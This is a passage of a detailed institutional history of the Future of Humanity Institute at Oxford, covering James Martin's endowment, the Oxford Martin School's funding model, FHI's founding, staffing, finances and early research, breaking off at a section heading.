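# James Martin's gift to Oxford and the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute

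## James Martin's gift and the school it created

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It was one of the first academic groups to work on AI safety and on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home. Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had none of these at the start. Its first money therefore had to come from an unusual source.

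The gift came from James Martin (1933–2013), who had made a fortune explaining computers to businesses. Martin grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, a small town in the English Midlands, and read physics at Keble College, Oxford, on a scholarship. He joined IBM in 1959. According to an obituary in The Valley Reporter, a local paper from a town where he once lived, he worked on Sabre, the American Airlines booking system that was the first commercial system to process transactions as they happened. He later led the overall design of a worldwide reservations system for the British airline BOAC. His textbook on programming such systems came out in 1965 and sold well, and by the mid-1980s its publisher, Prentice Hall, had published more than 60 others by him.

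Martin became known to the general public through *The Wired Society*, which he wrote in 1977 during a year away from IBM. In it he forecast that ordinary people everywhere would be using global information networks by 2000, and the book earned a Pulitzer nomination. Williamson (2013) writes in *Dr James Martin* that he also toured that year with a seminar for executives, and that the year's work brought in a million dollars, which persuaded him to leave IBM for good. In 1981 he set up a consulting firm, James Martin Associates, which grew into a large international business and was later renamed Headstrong. He moved to Bermuda and bought an island there in 1997.

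Martin's interest in human survival came later. The Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013) traces the Oxford project to a lecture he gave in Hong Kong on 12 September 2001. He had revised the talk to cover the previous day's attacks, but the first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system. Martin said afterwards that this made him see he had to turn from the details of technology to human survival. The Valley Reporter's obituary dates his worry about climate change, nuclear proliferation and poverty to around 1990, so the lecture may have mainly prompted him to act on concerns he already had.

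He set out his views in a book, *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2006), and a film of the same name, in which he interviews Bostrom among others. The film's synopsis, in Singularity Weblog's *James Martin's The Meaning Of The 21st Century*, says "This is a make-or-break century", on the ground that what people do or fail to do in the next 20 years will settle the fate of civilisation for centuries. *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century*, Martin's short adaptation of the book (2007), lists the problems he saw. Most would have suited any development agency, such as poverty, population, fisheries, pandemics and terrorism, but numbers 12 to 14 are the Singularity (machine intelligence improving itself at an accelerating rate), existential risk, and transhumanism (the use of technology to alter human beings radically). Under the Singularity, Martin wrote that people would need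 technical controls "to ensure that our machines act in our best interests", which is close to what researchers now call AI alignment. The list was published after FHI was founded, so it is weak evidence of what he thought before he knew Bostrom's work, but it does show that he took FHI's subjects seriously in his own right.

Martin's first large gift to Oxford was smaller and narrower in purpose than the one that created the school. Times Higher Education reported that he had promised £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilization, and that this could rise above £1 million a year within 20 years. It called the gift the biggest to a British university by a former student. The institute opened in 2004 in Oxford's business school.

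According to The Independent's *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, Martin told a reporter in the week of the launch that the idea for the larger plan came from a meeting in Bermuda three years earlier with John Hood, who had since become Oxford's vice-chancellor. Hood took up the idea as soon as he arrived in Oxford. The James Martin 21st Century School (the School) opened in June 2005 and absorbed the earlier institute.

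Martin wanted the school to work across disciplines. He complained to Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, that university researchers had become too specialised, when the big problems needed several disciplines at once. As a student he had gone to lectures outside his subject, including Bertrand Russell's and Isaiah Berlin's, and he thought students in 2005 no longer did that. He had spent far more of his life in America than in Britain, but he told The Independent that an American university would have looked for a technological fix. He hoped for something more human from Oxford.

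### How much he gave

Sources give at least five different figures for the 2005 gift: £60 million, £62 million, £65 million, "more than £70 million" and $100 million. They almost certainly all refer to the same gift.

The sterling figure from the time is £60 million, which Guinnessy gave in August 2005 with a rounded conversion to $100 million in brackets. The School itself used the dollar figure in later years. Later writers seem to have converted the dollars back to pounds at the exchange rate of the day. In April 2010, *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010) equated $50 million with £32.6 million. At that rate $100 million is £65.2 million, and the student newspaper Cherwell printed £65 million when Martin died, in *Oxford University's largest private donor found dead*. In March 2009 the pound was weaker and $50 million was worth about £36 million, which would make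 $100 million about £72 million. That is probably the origin of the "more than £70 million" in *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter on Bostrom and FHI.

Alternatively, the higher figure may count the earlier institute and the School together. Paying £670,000 a year at 5% requires £13.4 million in capital, which brings £60 million to £73.4 million. Under either explanation, the School did not get an extra £10 million in 2005.

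The £3 million a year that also appears in reports from the time is the income from the gift. The £60 million was an endowment, capital that the university invests so that it can spend the yearly income indefinitely. *Oxford looks to solve world's problems*, a news report of the launch, has both numbers: a centre costing £3 million a year, paid for by a £60 million endowment. The arithmetic is simple:

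£3 million ÷ £60 million = 0.05, or 5% a year.

The investments have to earn 5% a year above inflation for the £3 million to keep its buying power for ever. The notice on CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes an "indefinite annual endowment" of £3 million, which does not distinguish the capital from the income.

Totals for Martin's lifetime giving include a second gift of $50 million, pledged in 2009, which brings the sum to $150 million. The Valley Reporter gives that total, and the Los Angeles Times says "more than" that. Williamson's obituary gives the two gifts in sterling, as £60 million followed by £30 million. Cherwell's statement that his donations "greatly exceed £100 million" is harder to reconcile with these figures. At the March 2009 exchange rate, $150 million was worth £108 million. The Institute for Science and Civilization would add to that, but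 "greatly" still seems too strong.

The Oxford Martin School's biography of its founder, *Dr James Martin*, describes his gift as the largest in Oxford's more than 900 years. Comparisons over that span are unreliable because nobody can put a sensible modern price on medieval land, but among modern gifts the claim seems to have been correct in 2005.

Judged by the headline figures, Martin's record for the largest gift to Oxford lasted five years. In September 2010 the industrialist Leonard Blavatnik committed £75 million to found a school of government. The Blavatnik School of Government (2010) cautiously called this one of the most generous gifts in Oxford's history. Martin had by then given about £90 million in two instalments, so whether Blavatnik had overtaken him depends on whether one compares single gifts or each donor's total. Spear's, a magazine about wealth, ranked single gifts and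 put donations of £75 million ahead of Martin's, which it gave as £62 million.

In 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million for a humanities building. The university's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* calls it the largest single donation "since the Renaissance". Later additions had brought his support to £185 million when the building opened, according to the university's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025). Schwarzman therefore surpassed Martin in both largest single gift and total giving, even after adjusting for British inflation between 2005 and 2019. Ough's phrase for the 2005 gift, "what was then the biggest", is the accurate one.

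### The hub and the spokes

The School had no undergraduates and, at first, hardly a building. An Oxford press officer described it to Guinnessy as "a virtual school in a way". Its design had two parts, according to CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, which drew on the School's own website.

The School had a central hub, made up of a director, a small administrative staff and around ten James Martin Fellows, whom it could choose from inside or outside the university. The spokes were research institutes, each with its own leader and subject. To become a spoke, a group needed a project outline with clearly defined objectives. If the School accepted the outline, it funded the group for three years. The design depended on the spokes being "changeable", as CORDIS calls them. No spoke had a lasting claim on the permanent endowment, so the School could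 drop one problem and take up another without waiting for anyone to retire.

The Institute for Science and Civilization, which Martin had founded earlier, was the only institute exempt from the three-year limit, because its job was to bring together the work of the others. Martin had also already promised it funding, with increases expected 20 years ahead, and a three-year grant would have fit poorly with that promise.

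The School's first institutes included the Institute for the Future of the Mind under the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the Oxford Institute of Ageing under Sarah Harper, and the Environmental Change Institute under Diana Liverman. In *Reinventing the future at Oxford*, a visitor from the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation, counted ten institutes in all. By December 2008 the School had twelve, which it presented in a series of short recorded talks. They included FHI, which had been set up for an initial three years.

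If the School had divided its £3 million annual income evenly among the ten institutes and spent nothing on the hub, each institute would have had £300,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers and their overheads. The grants could get work started but could not support a large institute for long, and some institutes clearly relied on other income. The Independent mentions a £7.2 million government contract for climate research at the launch, more than two years' income from the whole endowment.

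Martin wanted people to think about the whole century, but the School in effect hired them three years at a time. The argument for fixed terms is that a permanent institute can continue long after its question is worth studying, while a fixed term forces somebody to ask whether the work is any good. The disadvantage is greatest for researchers with unfashionable subjects. An institute of ageing can ask a medical research council for funding on the strength of its results when the three years are up, but in 2005 a group studying human extinction had almost nowhere else to apply.

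### The 2009 challenge and a new name

In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered the School up to another $50 million to match what other donors gave within a year. "People thought I was nuts", he later said in the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010).

Thirty donors, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, gave at least $1 million each, by Newman's account, and the School had its match by April 2010. The Oxford Martin School announced that it had raised $100 million. This was new money, separate from the 2005 endowment. Half came from Martin and half from the 30 donors, and it went to specific research projects.

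Oxford academics had submitted more than 35 applications for a share of the funding, and the School chose 19. Fifteen were new institutes or programmes, on subjects as varied as vaccine design, tidal power, geoengineering and computational cosmology. The other four added projects to existing spokes such as the International Migration Institute. The School's list grew from 14 to 29 institutes and programmes, which it grouped under four themes, with FHI under "ethics and governance". Some of the earlier spokes had also changed. The Environmental Change Institute, one of the original spokes, no longer had its own entry, and the Institute for Science and Civilization had become the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society.

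The School relaunched in autumn 2010 as the Oxford Martin School, a change that the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* attributes to this expansion. By October 2025 the School had supported more than 100 programmes, according to its *20 Years of Impact* (2025).

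## How Bostrom's institute won a place in the School

Nick Bostrom had no permanent post at Oxford when Martin made his gift. Bostrom's *CV* lists a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship from 2003 to 2005, so his funding was due to end the year the School opened. He was 32 and had taught at Yale after finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and had been writing about existential risk since at least 2001, but neither transhumanism nor existential risk was likely to get him a lectureship in philosophy.

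### The approach to the university

The chapter on FHI in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) gives the fullest account of how Bostrom got the money. It draws on interviews with Bostrom and his colleagues about 20 years after the events. Bostrom had already come across Martin when he heard from Julian Savulescu, Oxford's professor of practical ethics, that Martin was planning to pay for research on the future. Bostrom then went to the university's development office, which deals with donors, and argued that the plan should include his own subjects.

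Savulescu had an interest in the gift himself. The School funded his project on the ethics of stem cells, cloning and genetics, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences (BEP), from June 2005, according to the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Institute for Science and Ethics*. He and Bostrom were already collaborators, and by that autumn they were working on a book about human enhancement. Savulescu was also worried about extinction, and in October 2005 he told The Guardian that people had "unjustified certainty that we'll continue to exist as a species" over the next 100 years. His project reprinted the interview in its first newsletter, BEP (2006).

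FHI staff used to say that Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism at one of the dinners where Oxford liked to seat donors next to interesting academics. An FHI veteran, whom Ough does not name, said Martin was "blown away". The story is second-hand, and Martin died in 2013. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he no longer remembers which dinner happened when. Sandberg told Ough that Bostrom was at his most charming when explaining why a question mattered, but Sandberg was not yet working at Oxford and could not vouch for the dinner.

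*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's earlier magazine version of the chapter, tells the story with fewer caveats than the book and says Bostrom sat next to Martin. The two probably talked over dinner at some point, perhaps more than once, but the approach to the development office is more certain.

Martin also produced a documentary in which Bostrom appears. The magazine version dates it to 2006, after FHI had started, so it shows that Martin took Bostrom seriously but not how Bostrom got his grant. Bostrom's fellowship at the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, which Martin had founded earlier, is a better-documented connection. Bostrom's CV dates the fellowship to 2005–2006 but gives only years, so it may have come before or after the School agreed to fund FHI.

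Nobody seems to have published an account of the decision. The School chose its institutes based on project outlines, and Bostrom presumably had to write one. Sandberg recalled that Martin argued for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research, but he was describing Martin's support once FHI existed. Martin's enthusiasm may well have helped at the selection stage too, though no public document shows him asking the School to take FHI on.

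### When FHI began

Everyone agrees that FHI began in 2005. The month depends on which event one counts.

Timelines Wiki puts FHI's founding in June, when the School opened. This is possible, since Savulescu's project dates its own start to the same month. However, CORDIS did not mention FHI when it reported on the School in early July and named three other institutes that the School would fund. Those were only examples, so the omission is weak evidence against a June founding.

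Sandberg came to Oxford for an interview in July. Staff of the Faculty of Philosophy questioned him in the Ryle Room, where he explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. The interview may have been for a post on an EU-funded project about human enhancement, so it is not firm evidence that FHI was already recruiting. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* lists him as a Uehiro Centre researcher on that project in 2006–2007 and as an FHI fellow only from 2007. In practice he worked for both groups from the start.

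FHI's website was up by 13 October, the date of a copy held by the Internet Archive. Weekly graduate seminars on topics relevant to FHI and Savulescu's programme also began that term. In the summer term of 2006, BEP described the seminars as being in their third term, so the first was in autumn 2005.

FHI's first achievements report counted its publications from November 2005. Institutes often start such a count when their grant starts, so the School's funding may have begun that month, although no published accounts confirm this.

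Sandberg started work in January 2006. On 13 March FHI held its first workshop, on methods for studying "big issues for humanity", and Savulescu spoke there about methods in applied ethics. The first progress report followed in April. FHI and Savulescu's programme planned a joint launch conference for October 2006, about a year after FHI was formally established.

### The terms

No grant agreement between the School and FHI has come to light, and Bostrom's project outline, if it survives, is not public. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives the founding year and the source of the money, but not the amount or conditions. This account of the terms therefore relies on later descriptions by people who worked under them and on a few documents from the time.

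The best-documented term of the arrangement is its length. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement gives it as "initially for a 3-year period", and Sandberg's report repeats the phrase. Both documents date from 2024, but the three-year period matches the School's general rule for new institutes.

According to Sandberg, FHI's job within the School was to scan the horizon for long-term, overarching issues, while the other institutes dealt with more specific topics. Savulescu's programme, for example, worked on stem cell science, cloning, artificial reproduction and the new genetics, all of which were already in laboratories or clinics. FHI could ask what would happen to humanity if people used such techniques to change human nature over generations, and whether humanity would survive long enough for that to matter. Under its director Ian Goldin, the School also pressed its researchers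 to answer the "so what?" question, meaning how their work could change anything outside the university. Sandberg remembered this as helpful because the School would pay for policy outreach around the world.

The School had no department of its own to house staff, so FHI was also based in the Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom already worked. In June 2006 Savulescu's newsletter called FHI a "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty". The Future of Humanity Institute's *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship in Interdisciplinary Science or Philosophy*, a job advertisement with a pay scale from October 2008, describes FHI as part of the School but hosted by the Faculty. The fellow would have two years to run an independent research programme, and would also have to help Bostrom with his research and take part in examining and administration for the Faculty.

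The School gave FHI its purpose and its first money, while philosophers had a say in whom it could hire. Sandberg wrote that appointment panels included faculty members from outside FHI, and that candidates had to produce work they could understand. This constrained an institute that wanted people from several disciplines, and the relationship with the Faculty later broke down. In 2005, though, the arrangement let a postdoctoral fellow start an institute within months, using a department that already knew how to run interviews and issue contracts.

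### The first research programme

The Future of Humanity Institute first appeared online as a single page on Bostrom's personal website. The page is undated, uses the name "Oxford Future of Humanity Institute", or OXFHI, and gets the School's name slightly wrong. It also has a notice that jobs will be advertised "in the near future". These details suggest that Bostrom wrote it in the summer of 2005, after the School launched and before the proper website appeared in October.

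The page sets out four programmes, each as a list of questions.

"Global catastrophic risks" covered the biggest threats to human survival and other global dangers. Its questions were how likely these disasters were, what methods researchers would need to study them, and whether there were cost-effective ways to reduce the risks.

"Maximizing human potential" was about using science and medicine to improve thinking, healthy lifespan, mood and reproductive choices. Its questions included how different interventions interact and how to predict whether an intervention would make a life better.

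"Ethics and public perception of human enhancement" examined how people in different cultures judge enhancement and what influences their judgments. It also examined whether those judgments are justified or the product of bias, and the implications for public policy.

The last programme, "The impacts of future technologies and human transformation", was the most miscellaneous. It asked how "radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence" would influence the human future. (Molecular manufacturing means building objects with atomic precision.) It also asked about the long-term effects of changing human nature, and what could be concluded from three puzzles about humanity's place in the universe:

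- The simulation argument is Bostrom's own. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are inside one. So either almost no civilisations reach that stage, or almost none of those that do run the simulations, or we are probably simulated ourselves.
- The doomsday argument treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. There is then a 95% chance that a given person is not among the first 5% to be born, so the total would probably be less than 20 times the number born so far. Many philosophers reject the assumption of a random draw.
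- The Fermi paradox is the contrast between the enormous number of planets and the lack of any sign of alien life. One possible explanation is that civilisations rarely last long.

Each of these bears on how long humanity is likely to last, without relying on data about any particular danger. The page calls the constraints they imply "alleged", which suggests that Bostrom wanted to examine the arguments rather than take their conclusions as given.

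AI appears once among the 17 bullet points, as one of two examples in the final programme, while enhancement has two programmes to itself. The page then describes a plan to provide background missing from "contemporary bioethical and biopolitical discussions", and does not mention computer science. This emphasis fitted both the Faculty and Savulescu's interests, and it probably made the project easier to approve than an institute for studying machine superintelligence would have been. Bostrom also seems to have been sincere about it, since he was writing a lot about enhancement at the time.

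Although the mention was short, he was not ignoring AI. At the joint seminar on 25 April 2006, he presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should aim at what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The other topic that afternoon was whether parents should select against disability. Yudkowsky's paper was the only one on AI among the titles announced for that term, and several of the others were about embryos.

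Bostrom was open to changing the four programmes. In the first progress report, which Sandberg quotes, he called the research agenda "opportunistic" and said FHI would look for questions that researchers could analyse and whose answers would do most to help humanity "navigate its future". According to Timelines Wiki, he named three streams of work in a speech at an event marking FHI's launch: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. This list made methodology a separate subject and no longer had a heading for future technologies.

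The mission statement changed less. On the early page, FHI's goal is to be "humanity's best effort at understanding" its long-term future. The October 2005 website changes this to "understanding and evaluating". Apart from the institute's shorter name, the next sentence is the same in both versions and commits FHI to studying how technology may change human beings and "transform the human condition". The small addition describes more accurately the work of a group of philosophers, who would ask which futures would be good as well as which were likely. Two years later FHI dropped the claim about humanity's best effort and wrote of pursuing "big picture questions for humanity".

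### Staff and offices

FHI's mission was ambitious, but in its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, according to Sandberg. Bostrom told Ough that he was looking for "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work without a settled method.

Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had just finished a travelling exhibition about the brain. He knew Bostrom from the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and both lodged in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement and new technology. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel, a specialist in theoretical ethics, followed in December. Including Sandberg, that makes four people by the end of the first full year. Sandberg counted three, possibly because his own formal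 post was at the Uehiro Centre.

Their offices were in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street, a maze-like building that the university used for small centres and research groups. Savulescu's programme and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003, were in the same building.

The Uehiro Centre did a good deal of the practical work of starting FHI. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, then at the Centre, helped to set up the institute, and a surviving page of her notebook shows possible names she tried out for it. The Centre also gave Sandberg his first formal post, and he wrote that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" it for a long time. Both groups thought practical ethics could cover global policy and the interests of future generations as well as bedside medical decisions. They remained neighbours in Littlegate House until FHI moved out in 2021.

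## What FHI received from the School, and what it paid for

Most of the money for this small staff came from the School. Sandberg lists the amounts in a footnote to his 2024 report:

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The School, core grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The School, through FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, as a supplement to FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
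| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

FutureTech was the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, another research programme in the School. Bostrom directed both it and FHI, and the two shared staff.

The footnote also splits FHI's funding for 2005–2016 into 60% from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The exact shares depend on whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. If it does, the total is £4.16 million and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. If it does not, the total is £4.385 million and the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%. The first set is closer to the footnote's split, but both match it when rounded to the nearest 10%, so the split does not show whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000.

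Neither total can be FHI's whole income, because the list leaves out research grants. An EU grant paid for FHI's first major project. In 2015 the European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million, and FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that was distributing money from Elon Musk and others. The main part of the $1.8 million was a £1 million grant that FHI shared with a Cambridge centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Adding the two 2015 awards at the exchange rates of the time raises the total to about £6.8 million and lowers the School's share to 37%. FHI would have spent much of that money after 2016, so the 60% figure fairly describes its first decade, though it leaves out the EU grant.

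The core grant was small by the School's standards. It was £1.3 million over seven years, or about £186,000 a year, which was 6% of the School's £3 million annual income. An even division among the ten original institutes would have given FHI £300,000 a year. FHI did better over a longer period. The School's ten-year review, Scott and Stewart's *Ideas into Action* (2015), puts total research spending since 2005 at £50 million across 45 teams, an average of £1.1 million each. FHI and FutureTech each got slightly more than that, and together they received 5% of the total.

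FHI also depended on the School more than most teams did. According to the same review, the School's £50 million helped researchers raise a further £184 million, or £3.68 for every pound. The review also gives this as "268% leverage", which is correct only if the £184 million includes the School's own money, in which case the ratio is £2.68. FHI's outside money on Sandberg's list comes to 66p for every pound from the School, and adding the two 2015 awards raises this to only about £1.70.

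According to FHI's annual report for October 2008 to September 2009, the School supplied "approximately half" the budget and philanthropists supplied the rest, £230,987. That implies a budget of around £462,000 and a School contribution of £231,000, well above the £186,000 average. The School may have paid more in some years than in others, or "approximately half" may have been loose, since £186,000 would still have been 45% of the budget. One unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308, which was 70% of the donations and over a third of the budget.

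Donations on this scale were too small for the matched-funding challenge that Martin launched in March 2009. He would match only gifts of at least $1 million, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009). That was about £720,000 at the time, and all of FHI's donors together had given less than a third of it. When the School announced the results in summer 2010, it marked new programmes and newly funded projects in its list, but FHI's entry had neither label.

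### When the School stopped paying

Sources disagree about when the School's support for FHI ended. The Oxford Martin School's page on FHI says direct funding ended in 2012, and the list of programmes in *Ideas into Action* gives the same date. But a later School news item, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), says FHI had School funding until 2015. Sandberg gives 2014 as the last year of School money.

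Separating the two grants resolves most of the disagreement. The core grant ended in 2012. FutureTech began in 2011 and its grant ended in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. The 2018 news item apparently treats both grants as funding for FHI.

That leaves two possible end dates for FutureTech, 2014 and 2015. The programme itself more likely ended in 2015. In January of that year the School was still describing a researcher as a FutureTech fellow, and its ten-year review, published after September 2015, listed no end date. Sandberg may have been counting the years in which the School paid the money, and FHI could have gone on spending it into 2015, but without the accounts this is a guess.

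The core grant lasted more than twice as long as the three years FHI was first promised. *Ideas into Action* lists ten programmes the School began funding in 2005. The School stopped funding two of them, on climate policy and world education, in 2008, and two more by 2011. The grants to FHI and Savulescu's programme continued until 2012, and the School was still funding the other four in 2015. So the School does not seem to have singled FHI out when it ended the core grant, and by then it was already paying for FutureTech.

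### What scarcity did to the research

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social impact of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre formed the project's Oxford branch, which studied cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or other methods to improve thinking. They held workshops on it in May 2006 and March 2007. Sandberg recalled that the researchers aimed to produce the "deliverables" the EU required and to use the protection this gave them to work on questions they cared about more.

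One of those other questions was whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap the next year. FHI would have had difficulty getting a philosophy department or a research council to pay for this work directly.

The money also affected what FHI wrote. According to Sandberg, staff felt strong pressure to produce papers that were "academically legible", and sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. FHI counted 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. That is almost two journal papers a month from about five researchers, though the count gives little indication of how many concerned humanity's future.

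Some of the work clearly did not fit the mission. Timelines Wiki's chronology of FHI for 2007 lists a conference on how people with different beliefs can reach agreement and a volume of essays on Wittgenstein. The conference at least bears on reasoning under uncertainty, but the volume is harder to connect to the mission.

In an online discussion about where to give money, one sceptic doubted that even half of any extra funding for FHI would go to the topics that mattered most. Sandberg quotes the reply from FHI's side, which blamed the spread of topics on a "lack of unrestricted funds", which FHI could have spent on any work within its mission, and on the lack of guarantees about future funding. FHI had to seek academic grants, which were tied to particular topics. The reply added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held the less relevant work against FHI. The argument is self-interested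 but plausible. An institute in this position can get stuck, because private donors want to see focused work before they give the money that would make it possible.

The work that brought in funding was not necessarily worse, either. FHI's report on its achievements in 2008–2010 highlighted 22 journal articles. By September 2011 Google Scholar had recorded 59 citations for them, 39 of which were for a single review of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg. That review had an advantage because a draft had been online since 2006. Even so, other academics were mostly citing FHI's work on cognitive enhancement, a subject it would soon decide was less important.

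Staffing was at its lowest in the same period. For half of 2008–2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were FHI's only research staff. Hillerbrand had left in October 2008, and Roache was on maternity leave for a year. Eric Mandelbaum, whom FHI chose from more than 170 applicants, did not start until June 2010 and left after about a year.

A budget of £462,000 should have covered more than two researchers, so lack of money cannot fully explain the small staff. Leave and slow recruitment contributed. Uncertain funding probably did too, because a third of the budget came from one person who might not give again, which made it risky to offer anyone a contract for several years.

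FHI still brought a field together in these years. From 17 to 20 July 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's business school. Topics included nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference*. AI was one subject among several, and Yudkowsky spoke. The conference gathered some contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had edited for Oxford University Press. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) reported that CNN covered the conference in advance and that a journalist from the magazine Reason wrote three articles about it.

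On 21 July, the day after the conference, the School hosted a workshop on what governments could do about such risks. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, ran the programme behind it, which belonged to Martin's earlier institute. FHI published the proceedings as a technical report, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008). FHI had only a handful of philosophers and would have struggled to arrange the workshop on its own, so the School was useful to it for more than its grant.

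FHI was still taking on work for the money several years later. In May 2013 it announced a partnership with Amlin, which insures other insurance companies. Insurers use models to estimate their losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters, and many of them use the same few. If one of these models underestimates the losses, all the companies that rely on it may set aside too little money and then fail together when a disaster comes. Amlin wanted to know whether this was a systemic risk like the one behind the 2007–08 financial crisis.

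The partners studied the models, their users' biases, and how beliefs spread through the industry. In 2015 they produced a scoring system for systemic risk. Sandberg thought the research useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later passed it to another Oxford institute. But Amlin's £0.9 million was more than FHI received from all its individual donors before 2016.

### FutureTech and the first AI safety posts

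Through the FutureTech programme, FHI received money for subjects much closer to its own interests. The School provided £1.2 million over three years, or £400,000 a year, more than twice the average core grant. The programme was meant to analyse the long-range course of technology and its effects on society. It studied machine superintelligence in detail, and human enhancement, synthetic biology and surveillance more broadly.

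FHI had already begun to turn towards AI. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence* at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, eight months before FutureTech launched. The new grant helped FHI hire people for this work, but it did not cause the change of direction. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who did much to make FHI's later AI conferences a success, joined because of FutureTech.

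The programme's best-known result was about jobs and had little to do with superintelligence. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different occupations. They had experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on those labels and on descriptions of the skills each job needs, and used it to score 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

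Sandberg calls this figure widely misunderstood. Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs machines could technically do, and did not forecast how many people would lose their work. Employers might not find it worthwhile to automate, for instance, and new jobs might appear. In 2015 the School set up a separate programme on technology and employment for them.

FutureTech also housed early AI safety researchers, though the School may not have paid for all of them. According to Sandberg, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 for technical work on AI safety.

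Dewey held a fellowship named after Alexander Tamas, a technology investor. The advertisement, preserved as ISPR's *Job* (2012), offered a three-year post within FutureTech to study the impacts, risks and foundations of machine intelligence, on a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. Tamas may well be the unnamed donor of the £225,000. The sum is roughly what a three-year post at that salary costs a university after pension contributions and overheads, but no source links the donation to the post. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), Dewey listed FutureTech and the Tamas fellowship separately among the ways in which FHI and its supporters had pushed for such research. This is consistent with Tamas having paid for the post but does not prove it. By then Dewey had helped to write a set of research priorities for safe AI with the computer scientist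 Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

The evidence that School money paid for Armstrong is stronger. He joined in September 2011, the month FutureTech launched. *Stuart Armstrong* (Danaylov, 2014) introduced him as a James Martin research fellow who worked on existential risks and AI in particular. FHI had also used that title for staff on the core grant, but that grant had ended by 2012, so in 2014 the title most likely referred to FutureTech. Armstrong was also the lead author on one of the programme's publications, a paper on the record of past AI predictions.

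FutureTech advertised another James Martin fellowship in spring 2012, this time on the social and economic effects of new technology. The advertisement, *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, listed machine intelligence as one of several possible subjects and offered one year full-time or two years part-time.

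## How the Final Report remembers the founding and explains the closure

Many of the details about FHI's early years come from one document, the Final Report that Sandberg wrote as the institute was closing. Oxford's online research archive dates its deposit to 12 April 2024, four days before FHI closed, and describes it as "an oral history and research summary". The archive lists Sandberg's department as the Faculty of Philosophy, whose bureaucracy he accuses in the report of gradually suffocating FHI.

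Sandberg warns in his preamble that the history is neither unbiased nor complete. Colleagues contributed to it, but the perspective is his own, and he calls it an epitaph. He had worked at FHI for 18 years and was losing his job. He devotes more than 30 pages to FHI's research and two to its last years. The hiring freeze and the closure get one five-sentence paragraph.

### Martin and the "three-year project"

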